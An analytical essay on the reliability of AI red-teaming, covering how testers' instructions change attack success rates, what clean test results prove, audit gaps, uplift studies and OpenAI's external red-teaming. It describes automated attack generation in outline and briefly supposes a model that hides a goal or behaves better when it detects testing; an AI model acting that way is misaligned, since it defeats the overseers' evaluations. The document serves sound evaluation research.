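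The researchers started with five sets of instructions that organisations had given to human testers. The instructions came from Anthropic's crowdworker exercise, a chatbot exercise at Meta, a study at the South Korean university KAIST, a security test by the company Gray Swan, and a competition involving the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The shortest set, from KAIST, has 73 words, and the longest, from the AISI competition, has 373.

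A small language model, GLM-4.7-Flash, rewrote each of these templates to ask for a particular harm. There were three risk domains: harm to people's autonomy, physical harm and psychological harm. The researchers described each at three levels of specificity. For autonomy, the broad level was any loss of people's ability to make their own decisions. The intermediate level was the misuse of intellectual property, and the narrow level added a specific example, getting the model to produce a long passage from the novel *Snow Crash*. Combining everything gave:

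5 templates × 3 risk domains × 3 levels = 45 sets of instructions

The same small model then wrote 100 attack prompts from each set of instructions, and an existing program refined them automatically. The targets were five open-weight models: three from Mistral, a compressed version of the larger GLM-5.2, and GLM-4.7-Flash itself.

45 sets × 100 prompts × 5 targets = 22,500 attacks

Technical failures spoiled 1,688 of the 22,500 attacks, leaving 20,812. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored every reply from 1 to 10, and 6 or more counted as a success. Overall, about 17% of the attacks succeeded.

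| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate | How the researchers varied it |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Broad 18.3%, intermediate 16.1%, narrow 17.3% | Assigned |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% | Measured afterwards |
| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% | Came with the template |
| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% | Came with the template |

The researchers chose the risk domain and the level of specificity, and used every combination with every template. This has a similar benefit to random assignment, although nothing was randomized, because a difference between templates cannot explain a difference between levels. For the other three properties, they sorted the 45 rewritten texts into three groups by length and noted which templates had originally contained examples or definitions. Those results are observational, so something else about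 the texts could explain them.

### Does being specific help?

Feffer and colleagues report that broad and narrow instructions both did better than intermediate ones. This is true of the average across the three risk domains, but only psychological harm shows the pattern on its own. Its success rate fell from 20.7% to 16.0% and then rose to 22.7% as the instructions became more specific. For physical harm, the rate fell from 14.6% to 13.1% to 12.5%. For autonomy, it fell slightly from 19.2% to 18.9% and then dropped to 15.3%. Someone testing for physical harm who read only the average might conclude that narrow instructions work better than intermediate ones, although they did worse in that domain.

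The researchers suggest that precise instructions help an attacker concentrate, but backfire if they point to a topic that developers have guarded heavily or leave too few things to try. This is reasonable, but the experiment cannot rule out a simpler explanation, because moving from the broad to the intermediate level also changed the subject. Pressuring someone into a decision and copying a novel are different kinds of misbehaviour, and a model may be better at refusing one of them. The experiment also used only one intermediate harm and one narrow example in each risk domain. It therefore gives good evidence that the harm named in the instructions affects the results, but weaker evidence about the effect of specificity.

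### What the mixed model does

Simple averages can mislead when several things vary together, so the researchers also fitted a mixed model. In a comparison of two ways of teaching arithmetic in twenty schools, for example, some schools would get better results whatever the method. A mixed model gives each school its own starting level and estimates the effect of the method on top of that. In this experiment, each target, template and risk domain had its own starting level, and the researchers estimated the effects of specificity, length, examples and definitions.

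The calculation uses odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A success rate of 17% means odds of 0.17 / 0.83, or about 0.20. According to the mixed model, a typical change of risk domain multiplies the odds by about 1.24, and a typical change of target model multiplies them by about 1.31. Starting from 17%, changing the risk domain would give a success rate of about 20%, and changing the target model instead would give about 21%. Feffer and colleagues conclude that the choice of harm matters nearly as much as the choice of model.

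That holds only for the models they compared, which were similar enough that switching between them made little difference. When the researchers added a proprietary frontier model that resisted attacks much better, the estimated spread between targets rose from 0.273 to 1.742 on the mixed model's logarithmic scale. A spread of 1.742 corresponds to a multiplier of about 5.7 (e^1.742). So the choice of harm may matter nearly as much as the choice between two fairly weak models, but a buyer choosing between a weak model and a strong one should worry much more about the model. The figure of 1.24 is also rough because it comes from only three risk domains.

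The mixed model is poor at predicting whether a given attack will work. The four properties of the instructions account for 6.2% of the variation in outcomes, and adding the target, template and risk domain raises this to 10.1%. Low figures are common with yes-or-no outcomes, and a difference in averages can still be real despite them.

All four properties were statistically significant by the usual tests, but these tests probably overstate the evidence. There were 20,812 results but only 45 texts, and attacks written from the same text are likely to resemble one another. The mixed model has no separate baseline for each text, so it treats the results as more independent than they are.

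### Examples, definitions and the five templates

Two of the five templates, Anthropic's and AISI's, contain examples. Two, Meta's and AISI's, define the harm. Each comparison is therefore really between two templates and the other three, and the published averages reveal how much depends on a single pair. If every template contributed about the same number of valid attacks, then:

(Anthropic + AISI) / 2 = 21.7%

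(Meta + AISI) / 2 = 15.1%

Anthropic − Meta = 2 × (21.7 − 15.1) ≈ 13 percentage points

The averages for the templates without examples or definitions lead to almost the same answer. Much of the apparent benefit of examples and the apparent disadvantage of definitions could therefore come from Anthropic's template working far better than Meta's.

The two templates differ in many other ways. Meta told its testers to avoid clearly offensive wording and keep each message to 30 words, and at least one rewritten version kept the word limit. Some of the attacking model's first prompts from Meta's template were just small talk, including a remark that the user was "feeling really maxed out". A 30-word limit might well weaken an attack more than a definition does. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that the templates with definitions may have been less effective for other reasons. An experiment that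 only added or removed a template's examples would settle this.

The effect of length is also hard to separate from the effect of examples, because the two longest templates are also the two with examples. Long instructions did slightly better than short ones in the simple averages, but short ones did better after the mixed model adjusted for the other properties. Medium-length instructions did worst in both analyses, so that finding is more reliable. The researchers suggest that short instructions let the attacking model use what it learned in training and long ones give it plenty to build on, while medium ones restrict it without helping enough. They base this explanation partly on a few examples they selected, so it remains a guess.

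### Would people react in the same way?

The attacker in the experiment was a language model following instructions written for people. The researchers chose human instructions because those for automated attackers are closely tied to particular software and hard to rewrite one feature at a time. Giving human instructions to a model differs from ordinary practice, however, and some of the results seem peculiar to that arrangement. One starting prompt about intellectual property requested the first page of the US Constitution, which is not under copyright. Another, intended to be about autonomy, asked for an explanation of climate change. The automatic refinement may have improved such prompts, but a human tester would probably have discarded them.

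A language model can also refuse to attack, and the researchers had to switch off the attacker's step-by-step reasoning because it led to refusals. A clear definition of harm might trigger an attacking model's safety training but help a person understand the job better. This experiment is therefore not a good reason for organisers of human exercises to remove their definitions.

Some evidence suggests that instructions steer people as well. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) gave 225 human red-teamers randomly generated combinations of instructions, which specified, for example, the rule the chatbot should break and, for hate speech and stereotypes, the group it should insult. They sorted samples of conversations from STAR, Anthropic's crowdworkers and DEF CON by topic. A cluster about gender and racial bias contained 25% of the STAR conversations, but only 4% of Anthropic's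 and 1% of DEF CON's. The crowdworkers and conference visitors had more open-ended instructions, yet they did not cover a clearly wider range of topics, but concentrated on different ones, such as criminal acts and passwords.

This comparison was not an experiment either, since the exercises used different people and models. Weidinger and colleagues also warn that detailed instructions may hinder experts, who know things the organisers did not think to ask for. Their most worrying result is that few testers covered the subject that real users complained about most. Ordinary advice and recommendations made up 30% of the conversations that users of a commercial system had flagged as bad, but about 1% or less of the red-teaming sample from each of the three sets of instructions.

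In the original KAIST exercise, participants tried to bring out stereotypes about students at South Korea's provincial universities, and the organisers gave them a card suggesting six strategies. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), one participant recalls returning to the card repeatedly at first. That participant used the same strategy from it in five of eight attacks. In the simulation, the KAIST template has only a placeholder where the card should be, and Feffer and colleagues count it among the templates without examples. The simulated attacker apparently lacked the suggestions that the human testers had relied on.

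### One judge for everything

The researchers used Gemini as the only judge so that different marking standards would not distort the comparison. This was sensible, but it means every success rate depends on what Gemini classifies as harmful. In *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026), the measured success rate of one attack method ranged from 6% to 88% depending on which language model was the judge. Each judge also helped steer the attacks in that study, so differences in marking may not explain the whole range.

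*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same judge can err more often on one kind of attack than on another. Such uneven errors can distort the comparison between instructions, whereas a judge that was equally strict or lenient everywhere would not necessarily change it. Suppose that 10% of the replies are truly harmful under two sets of instructions, and the judge catches them all. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the harmless replies in one set and 10% in the other, the reported rates will be 14.5% and 19%. The judge's errors alone produce this 4.5-point gap, which is slightly larger than the gap between medium and long instructions in the experiment.

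Such errors can reverse a ranking of attack methods. In one case in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the method that seemed most successful became the least successful after a correction for harmless replies that the judge had wrongly flagged as harmful. Feffer and colleagues describe their success rates as a rough guide to where results differ, and results from a single judge don't justify a much stronger claim. They could have made the rates more reliable by having people check a sample of replies from each set of instructions.

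### What the frontier model adds

Feffer and colleagues asked several companies for permission to attack their closed models and received no replies. They had authorised access to one proprietary frontier model, which they do not name, and used it to repeat the experiment in two ways.

One repeat of the experiment added the frontier model as a sixth target. All four properties stayed significant in the combined results, but 83% of those results came from the original experiment, so this is a weak test. The 4,153 attacks on the frontier model are more informative when analysed separately. Definitions had the clearest effect there, and specificity and examples only just passed the usual threshold for significance. Length, the strongest predictor in the original experiment, had no detectable effect. The paper's main text says that the frontier results support the earlier findings, but they do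 not support the finding about length.

In the other repeat, the frontier model rewrote the templates and attacked three of the original targets and itself. Its attacks succeeded more often. Specificity and length again had strong effects, though short and long instructions now did about equally well. Examples and definitions no longer had significant effects in the same kind of mixed-effects model as before, but they did when the researchers removed the separate baselines for the five templates.

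The researchers removed the starting levels because examples and definitions never vary within a template, which makes their effects hard to separate from those of the templates. But the starting levels were meant to keep other differences between templates from being mistaken for effects of examples or definitions. Without them, the results can't explain why some templates worked better than others.

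The effect of specificity therefore has the best support, because the researchers assigned how specific the instructions were and it mattered in every version of the experiment. Medium-length instructions still did poorly when the attacker was changed, but not against the strongest target. The claims about examples and definitions are reasonable, but they need a better experiment to test them.

### Two reports on one model

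Suppose two laboratories test GLM-5.2 for physical harm with the same attacker, the same judge and the same number of attempts. In its instructions, the first laboratory asks for any physical harm to people or property, while the second asks for replies that could lead to loss of life. Each publishes one sentence saying that it red-teamed the model for physical harm, followed by its attack success rate.

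The first laboratory would report 13.9% and the second 5.1%. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because the 95% confidence intervals run from about 11% to 17% and from about 3% to 7%. The second figure is lower because the second laboratory asked for something the model was better at refusing, but a reader who saw the reports in that order might well think the developer had fixed the model in between.

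The instructions can also change which of two models looks safer. These are the rates for GLM-5.2 and Mistral-Small, another of the targets:

| Harm named in the instructions | GLM-5.2 | Mistral-Small |
|---|---|---|
| Any physical harm | 13.9% | 11.5% |
| Loss of life | 5.1% | 15.0% |

With the broad instructions, the two models' attack success rates are too close to tell apart. With the narrower instructions, attacks succeed about three times as often on Mistral-Small as on the other model. A hospital choosing between the models would want to know which instructions the testers used, and would probably want to see the results for both sets. This is one of the largest differences in the results, and most changes of instructions mattered less. But a reader who sees only one success rate can't tell whether other instructions would have changed it a little or a lot.

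### The case for disclosing instructions

Feffer and colleagues go slightly too far when they argue that a success rate published without the testers' instructions is "uninterpretable". If attackers succeed 90% of the time, the system has a problem whatever the organisers told them. But the difference between 5% and 14% can easily come from the instructions, and developers often report differences of about that size when they say that a new model is safer than the last one.

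The testers' instructions also limit which risks an exercise covers, so the researchers call coverage a design decision. Better instructions are one of the cheapest ways to improve an exercise, because rewriting a page costs far less than hiring more testers or running a larger attacking model.

If instructions can raise the number of harmful replies that testers find, a developer that wants a reassuring result can choose instructions that lower it. A developer could also lower the number by accident, by reusing instructions that turned up few problems last time. Nobody outside the company could notice unless it disclosed the instructions.

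The main objection to publishing the instructions is that some details would help an attacker, a concern that came up in Anthropic's biosecurity exercise. The researchers accept this, and propose that developers who cannot publish the text describe it using the thirteen dimensions. A developer could say, for example, that its instructions ran to two pages, with definitions but no examples. This would be much better than nothing, but it would not make two exercises fully comparable. The templates in the experiment differed in several ways at once, so even with all their details available, it is hard to say which difference mattered.

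Publishing the full text also lets other people use it. The researchers could test Anthropic's instructions in 2026 because Anthropic had published them in 2022. The researchers have likewise released the 45 sets of instructions, but they share the attacks and replies only on request, with other researchers and with safety teams at the developers concerned.

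## What a red-teaming result can and cannot prove

If a tester gets the bookshop's chatbot to name the murderer, and the same request works again the next day, the chatbot has a flaw, no matter who the tester was, what instructions she had, or how many of her other requests failed. But if 300 requests produce no spoilers, those details matter, because the result shows only that these testers did not find a flaw.

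Even when a failure has been reproduced, much remains unknown, such as how often users would encounter the flaw and how much harm it would do. A test that finds no failure still provides some evidence, but how much depends mainly on how rare the failure is.

### Three hundred attempts without a failure

Suppose that the chatbot either never produces a harmful reply or produces one with probability p on each attempt. If it never does, a clean result is certain. Otherwise, the chance that n attempts produce no harmful replies is (1 − p)^n, assuming that the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't change the chances of another.

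The likelihood ratio compares how probable a result is under the two possibilities. For a clean result, the ratio in favour of "no harm" over "harm at rate p" is 1 / (1 − p)^n. After 300 clean attempts:

p = 1 in 100: 1 / 0.99^300 ≈ 20

p = 1 in 10,000: 1 / 0.9999^300 ≈ 1.03

A ratio of 20 is fairly strong evidence. Someone who started out thinking the two possibilities were equally likely should now be about 95% sure of "no harm". A ratio of 1.03 would move the same person from 50% to about 51%.

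A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 produces about 100 harmful replies in a million uses. A hospital could not accept 100 wrong drug doses, though a bookshop could tolerate as many spoilers. Testers would need about 30,000 attempts without a failure for that result to be 20 times as likely if the model never fails as if it fails at this rate.

A shortcut called the rule of three gives much the same answer. After n independent attempts with no failures, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 300 attempts, that limit is 1%, or up to 10,000 harmful replies in a million uses.

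### Where a clean result becomes strong evidence

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, develops this arithmetic into a general account of what a test can show. The paper is a single-author preprint from APIsec Research Labs, a security company's lab, so it may not have gone through peer review. Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary and dates from 1983. Readers can check most of it with a calculator, but the assumptions need closer scrutiny.

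Kaur's main concept is the evidential ceiling, the largest factor by which one result from a fixed testing budget can change the odds between two levels of risk. With a fixed set of prompts, the most reassuring result is no failures, so the likelihood ratio of a clean result is the most reassurance the test can provide.

Kaur compares a harm rate with half that rate, rather than with zero, because developers most often claim to have halved a risk. Clean results are weaker evidence in this comparison, since a model with the lower rate can also fail. After 300 clean attempts, the likelihood ratio in favour of 1 in 200 over 1 in 100 is only about 4.5, compared with about 20 for a rate of zero over 1 in 100.

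The next table applies Kaur's method to a test of 520 prompts, the number in AdvBench. It gives the change in the odds that the higher rate is the true one.

| Higher rate (compared with half of it) | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Divided by 13.7 | Divided by 6.8 |
| 1 in 200 | Divided by 3.7 | Divided by 1.8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Divided by 1.3 | Multiplied by 1.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | Divided by 1.03 | Multiplied by 1.9 |

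For rare harms, a clean result hardly changes the odds, while a single failure nearly doubles them. The two results change the odds equally at a harm rate of about 1 in 750, and above that rate the clean result changes them more. This threshold depends on the size of the test, and with ten times as many prompts it would be about 1 in 7,500.

Kaur describes the clean result as "outweighing" a failure, which makes this sound more surprising than it is. A model that fails once in 100 attempts should fail about five times in 520. A single failure in 520 is therefore evidence of a lower rate, and no failures is stronger evidence. The two results support opposite conclusions, with the clean one being the stronger evidence, only when the higher rate is between 1 in 750 and 1 in 375. As Kaur agrees, a reproduced failure settles whether the model can produce the harmful reply at all, while a clean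 result never can.

Kaur also calculates where testing stops being practical. If testing is limited to 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds that a model has any particular harm rate below about 1 in 72,000. Kaur does not claim that models help with biological weapons this rarely, since nobody has reliable figures. The 100,000-prompt limit is an assumption. A developer with enough computing power could go well beyond it using automated red-teaming, but testing for a harm 100 times rarer would take 100 times as many prompts.

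The number of clean prompts needed also depends on the stakes. A regulator might start from even odds and think a dangerous release would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. On Kaur's figures, this regulator would need 915 clean prompts for a harm rate of 1 in 100, and 92,097 for a rate of 1 in 10,000.

Showing that a new model is safer than an old one takes even more testing. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200, a developer would need about 3,700 prompts for each model. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the developer would miss the improvement more than three times out of four.

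### Testers search, they don't sample

These calculations treat attempts as random draws, but red-teamers drop approaches that fail, repeat ones that almost work, and borrow each other's tricks. Some of Anthropic's crowdworkers reused a template for insults, and OpenAI and Microsoft used early results to guide later rounds. The prompts in such exercises can't each be counted as an independent trial.

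For fixed sets of prompts, Kaur uses a standard correction from survey research. It divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a family of similar ones and ρ measures how closely their outcomes match. If the 300 prompts came in families of 25, with ρ at 0.1, the test would be worth about 88 independent prompts:

300 / (1 + 24 × 0.1) ≈ 88

The likelihood ratio against a harm rate of 1 in 100 would then fall from about 20 to about 2.4. This approximation is rough, but even mild repetition can remove most of the reassurance.

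A search can also be much more effective than its number of prompts suggests. A tester who thinks of asking for the murderer's name backwards might get past the filter on her third attempt, when ordinary questions would have taken thousands. Kaur therefore counts an adaptive tester's whole campaign as one trial, even if it includes a hundred prompts, each based on the last reply. A second trial must start again with a different person, or a different random starting point for a program, and carry nothing over from the first.

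What matters then is how well a campaign separates dangerous models from acceptable ones. Suppose a campaign has a 90% chance of getting a harmful reply from a dangerous model and a 10% chance of getting one from an acceptable model. If it finds nothing, the likelihood ratio in favour of "acceptable" is:

(1 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.9) = 9

A tester using a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean replies to match this at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. But if the campaign also has an 85% chance of succeeding against an acceptable model, the ratio falls to 1.5. Five clean campaigns of this kind give a combined ratio of 7.6, which is lower than the ratio from a single clean campaign of the better kind. Both kinds succeed against dangerous models 90% of the time, so a reader cannot tell from that figure alone which is more informative.

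Kaur invented these percentages as illustrations, and real ones are hard to obtain. A developer could estimate the 90% by having testers attack a model already known to be dangerous. OpenAI had a similar setup when its GPT-4 testers used versions with and without safeguards. The success rate against acceptable models is harder to estimate, because someone must first establish that a model is acceptable. The campaign will also seem more informative than it is if the target behaves better when it detects a test.

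Separate campaigns are seldom fully independent, because testers at one company tend to share instructions, tools and ideas about where to look. Anthropic's 150 hours of biosecurity testing might count as one trial or a dozen, depending on the undisclosed number of experts. Kaur's formulas are most useful for fixed sets of varied prompts. For a search by experts, the formulas show what information a reader would need, but published accounts rarely include it.

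Counts can also mislead when the set of prompts is fixed. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, where 4 of 328 prompts produced a reply more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five replies to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but did not publish how many of those were harmful. Readers therefore know the failure rate per prompt but not per reply, which is the rate users would experience.

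The prompts may also differ from what people actually type. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, with 9,089 real chatbot queries. The benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Most of the real queries were ordinary, so the comparison does not show how far benchmarks differ from real attacks. But it is a reason not to use a test's failure rate directly as a forecast for a million uses.

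### What laws ask for and what tests can show

More testing cannot distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one if both behave identically in every test. Suppose a model pursued a hidden goal only when it judged that nobody was testing it. A clean result would be just as likely with the hidden goal as without it, so the likelihood ratio would be 1 however many prompts the testers tried.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that governments increasingly expect evidence about properties such as whether a model has hidden goals. They examined 21 governance instruments, including laws, voluntary codes and AI companies' own safety frameworks. For each, they compared the access to a model that the required evidence seems to assume with the access outside testers usually get. They call the shortfall the audit gap. Outside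 testers mostly send prompts and read replies, which lets them show that a model has a capability or measure its bias, but not show that it has no hidden goals.

Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim fragile if outsiders cannot repeat the check, or if the evidence does not support the conclusion. A fragile claim may still be true, but regulators may treat it as better supported than it is.

Seth and Sankarapu's general argument is sound, but the inventory of 21 legal instruments behind it is less reliable. They checked only four of the instruments against the primary legal text and used secondary sources and official summaries for the rest. They write that four instruments have the most serious gap, but their table marks only three. One of the three is SB-53, a California law on the most powerful models. They give the European Union's rules for the largest general-purpose models a milder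 rating, although they list the same required access for both. By their own definition, the same access should lead to the same rating.

The difference seems to come from how much Seth and Sankarapu read into each law. SB-53 requires developers to describe how they assessed catastrophic risks and to report critical incidents within 15 days. Seth and Sankarapu infer that the description means little unless the developer can show, for example, that its model has no hidden goals. A lawyer might answer that the legislature asked only for disclosure, which the developer has provided. Seth and Sankarapu accept that a developer can obey the law while the gap remains, so the inventory of 21 instruments is better evidence that people may mistake compliance for proof than that the instruments require the impossible.

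As a remedy, they propose adding evidence from inside the model. In one experiment they cite, a simple classifier that read a model's internal activity caught 95–99% of deceptive replies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But those researchers had access to the model's internals, which outside testers generally lack. Seth and Sankarapu also acknowledge that such methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap.

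### The missing baseline

A failure can also prove less than it seems to. If a chatbot explains how explosives work in no more detail than an encyclopedia, its safeguard has failed, but the public may be in no more danger than before. To find out whether the model adds to the danger, testers need a baseline of what the user could do without it.

Red-team reports rarely show whether a person could have used a model's harmful reply, because the exercises usually end when the reply appears, according to Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*. Google, for example, asked specialists whether its Gemini models could accurately answer 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. The specialists could judge the accuracy of the answers, but not how much further an attacker would get with Gemini than with a search engine.

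Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT recommend experiments that compare people using ordinary tools such as web search, the AI working alone, and people using the AI. The uplift ratio is people's performance with the AI divided by their performance without it. If people complete 10% of a task with a search engine and 30% with the AI, the ratio is 3. If the AI also completes 30% alone, the people may only be passing on its work.

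The ratio should be reported with the original success rates, because a fivefold increase from one in a million is a very different problem from a fivefold increase from one in ten. Vaccaro and colleagues also propose treating the ratio as infinite, and applying the highest scrutiny, when people cannot do the task at all without the AI. But if ten novices all fail, their true success rate could still be as high as 26%, by the same arithmetic that applies to clean prompts, so an infinite ratio may only mean that the researchers recruited too few people.

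They ask for larger studies, with at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest increase that would matter for safety. They found that existing studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had problems such as small samples and missing control conditions. Some of the difficulty is unavoidable. Researchers cannot ask volunteers to build a real weapon, so they have to use safe substitutes, and success at those may not predict success at the real task.

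### Would another team find the same flaws?

In the *International AI Safety Report* for 2026, Bengio and colleagues write that red-teaming has a clear advantage over fixed tests because testers can adapt to a particular system and look for its worst behaviour. But they warn that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low, since flaws often escape notice, especially when testers have little access or few resources. They also report that researchers have questioned whether red-teaming results are reliable and reproducible, because the findings can change with the team, its instructions, the number of rounds and the tools the model can use.

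A tester can reproduce a single failure by sending the same prompt several times, but reproducing a whole exercise is much harder because a second team has to search for flaws from scratch. Suppose two teams work separately and each finds 20 flaws. If 18 are the same, the teams have probably found most of what testers like them can find. If only two are the same, many more flaws probably remain, and neither team could have known that from its own results.

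According to CSET's *AI Red-Teaming Design*, red-teaming practices vary widely because designers and testers must make many decisions with few established standards. For the same reason, Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that comparisons of attack success rates are meaningful when the rates validly measure comparable things under stated threat models.

### What security red teams do differently

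Computer security teams have worked for decades with tests that find no flaws but can't prove there are none. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that AI red-teaming should become a specialised form of security red-teaming. Three of them, Sinha, Feffer and Heidari, also wrote the Carnegie Mellon review.

They draw on an earlier comparison of 99 papers on AI red-teaming with 69 on security red-teaming. None of the AI papers reported the planning stage that comes before a security exercise, and none of the security papers reported an attack on an AI component. Researchers may have planned their tests without writing about it, so the comparison is better evidence about reporting than about practice. In slides summarising Sinha's research, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon, where Sinha works, agrees with Majumdar and colleagues that red-teaming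 neglects the wider system. It adds that generative AI red-teaming lacks a connection to real-world harm (SEI, 2026).

Before a security exercise, the testers and the system's owner agree on rules of engagement, which cover the scope, the threat model, what the testers may do, and when they may publish. If AI developers published such an agreement with a report that testers found no flaws, readers would know what the testers had tried to attack. Developers would also find it harder to narrow the target after seeing the findings.

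Security teams also try to base their threat models on what real attackers do. Sinha and colleagues repeat a criticism that jailbreak researchers often neglect easier ways to get the same content, such as a web search, and pursue small gains in attack success rates instead of asking what harm would follow.

Shared tools make tests easier to reproduce. Security testers have large, well-maintained software collections, such as Kali Linux and Metasploit, that another team can use to repeat a test. AI red-teaming tools are mostly research code, often unmaintained. Sinha and colleagues want AI teams to publish their tools and design them to record each test, though they acknowledge that attackers can use them too.

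They also want clearer duties to disclose flaws and act on them. Google, for example, later released models with the flaw that had made ChatGPT reveal its training data. They think better coordination might have prevented this.

Some methods from traditional security exercises will not transfer easily to AI red-teaming. Those exercises mainly concern harm to the organisation that owns a system, so they could miss harm to anyone else, such as job applicants. Critics of merging the two practices also worry that this would impose the wrong structure on AI red-teaming, which is changing quickly. Sinha and colleagues answer that attackers take the easiest route, whether through the model or the software around it.

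A programmer can often fix ordinary software with a small change to the code, but many known weaknesses in AI models have no known fix. Sinha and colleagues recommend handling these like Spectre, a family of flaws in computer processors that nobody can fully remove. Security teams block the known attacks and add other layers of protection to make new ones harder to carry out. A red team can confirm that a particular attack no longer works, but that result would provide little evidence about untried variations.

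## The charge of security theater and the developers' answers

Bruce Schneier, an American writer on computer security, coined the term "security theater" in his 2003 book *Beyond Fear*. A bank guard with an unloaded gun would be an example, since he reassures customers but would be little use in a robbery.

In their Carnegie Mellon review, Feffer and colleagues argue that using red-teaming as "a catch-all response to quiet all regulatory concerns" verges on security theater. This charge is narrower than the review's title suggests, because they do not call red-teaming itself theater. They think the public talk about red-teaming does more to calm regulators than to solve anything. They judge only what companies have made public, and they accept that companies may do good work they haven't disclosed.

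Taken literally, the charge of security theater applies to anyone who claims that red-teaming is enough, and developers rarely claim that in writing. OpenAI told NIST in early 2024 that it is not enough. A company can still give the impression that it is by mentioning red-teaming whenever someone asks about safety, but that is hard to prove.

People who call red-teaming theater often have a more specific criticism in mind, though not always the same one. They may mean that the exercises find nothing useful, that they find problems nobody fixes, or that outsiders can't tell whether they work well, even when they do.

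These complaints need different evidence. To show that exercises find nothing useful, a critic would have to compare the testers' findings with those of the developer's routine tests, or plant flaws in a model and count how many the testers miss. To show that nobody acts on the findings, the critic would need the developer's records of which flaws it fixed, left alone or put off fixing. It is much easier to show that outsiders cannot tell a good exercise from a poor one, because the critic only has to read what the developer published and ask whether a poor exercise could have led to the same text.

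### Red-teaming as reassurance

Spelda and Stritecky, who work in security studies at Charles University in Prague, argue in *Security practices in AI development* (2025) that red-teaming has done more to reassure the public than to make models safe. Their argument starts from what the available methods can achieve.

A developer trains a model on people's preferences, has red-teamers look for bad behavior that the training missed, and retrains the model on the prompts they found. Spelda and Stritecky argue that no number of rounds can guarantee that the model will behave well, because people give inconsistent feedback, the model may learn the wrong thing from it, and a general-purpose model can do more harmful things than anyone can list.

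Testing cannot close the gap either, according to an argument borrowed from ordinary software. The number of possible routes through a program grows exponentially with the number of decisions it makes. A program with 100 yes-or-no decisions can have up to 2^100 routes, and checking a billion of them every second would take about 40 trillion years. Testers therefore try a sample and predict how the program will behave on the remaining routes, using assumptions that nobody can check.

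According to Spelda and Stritecky, companies fill this gap with routines that manage public unease. The idea comes from research on how governments deal with terrorism and migration. A company acknowledges that its methods fall short and announces work to address the problem, which shows the public that somebody is in charge. Spelda and Stritecky think these routines changed what people understand by AI safety and prepared the way for Biden's order, which they read as accepting training and red-teaming as sufficient.

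Spelda and Stritecky are right that red-teaming cannot guarantee safety, since clean test results do not rule out failures. But a measure can be useful without offering a guarantee, as smoke alarms are. To show that red-teaming is theater, they would need evidence that repeated rounds of attack and retraining barely reduce harm. They measure neither this nor whether anybody felt reassured. Most of their evidence about how companies conduct red-teaming comes from Feffer and colleagues, so they offer a new interpretation of the same facts.

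Their reading of Biden's order also seems too strong. The order gave NIST 270 days to work out how to do red-teaming, so it can hardly have treated the matter as settled. They do say that red-teaming may have got into the order through a successful partnership between government and industry, but they clearly prefer the other explanation.

As a remedy, Spelda and Stritecky suggest small models for particular jobs, such as one that LinkedIn built to match candidates with vacancies. A narrower range of tasks ought to be easier to test, and the people affected could more easily take part. However, Spelda and Stritecky give no red-teaming results for such models, and the studies they cite report the models' performance and cost.

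### OpenAI's account of its outside testers

In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (November 2024), Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues describe how the company has used outside testers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. They write that red-teaming alone is not a panacea, and cite the Carnegie Mellon review in support. They also thank Michael Feffer, who co-wrote that review, for advice.

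OpenAI's staff usually decide first which areas to test, because they have seen the early results and know how the company built the model. Ideally, they attach a question to each area about who might harm whom, and how. Then they look for suitable testers, who may differ in profession, age, country or language. For GPT-4, the company prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and the risk that the model might act on its own or seek power. For DALL-E 3, it was more concerned about misleading and biased pictures. The outside testers can widen or narrow the areas once they start, but they begin from the developer's idea of what could go wrong.

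The version of the model that testers receive also affects what they can find:

| Version | What testers can learn | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, without safeguards | What the model is able to do | Hard to use, and unlike the final product |
| Before release, with some safeguards | Whether the model refuses when it should | Still unlike the final product |
| Before release, with safeguards in the model and around it | Whether outer layers such as filters work | May lack the monitoring and enforcement that come with release |
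| After release | How the real product holds up | The public is already using it |

A harmful reply from a model without safeguards is expected and mainly shows what the safeguards will have to stop, while a harmful reply from the released product means the safeguards have failed.

Testers' instructions may describe the model, its known weaknesses, its safeguards and the risks OpenAI most wants them to examine. In exploratory exercises, testers often get open-ended instructions. More structured exercises can set the topics, the threat models and the report format. Testers typically record each prompt and reply, the type of harm, how serious they think it is, and how they decided.

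OpenAI's staff then work out whether an existing policy covers each example. If none does, they decide whether to write one or to change how the model should behave. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that testers and the company may disagree about what is acceptable, but they do not explain who then decides, though presumably the company does.

Some findings become automated tests. Red-teamers found gaps in how DALL-E 3 handled misleading, sexual and self-harm images. OpenAI then had GPT-4 write many more prompts based on some of theirs, and used another GPT-4 program to check whether the system refused or rewrote the forbidden requests before they reached the image generator. This is a good use of an expensive exercise, because the company can rerun the test on later models at little cost, but the test will mostly catch problems that resemble the old ones.

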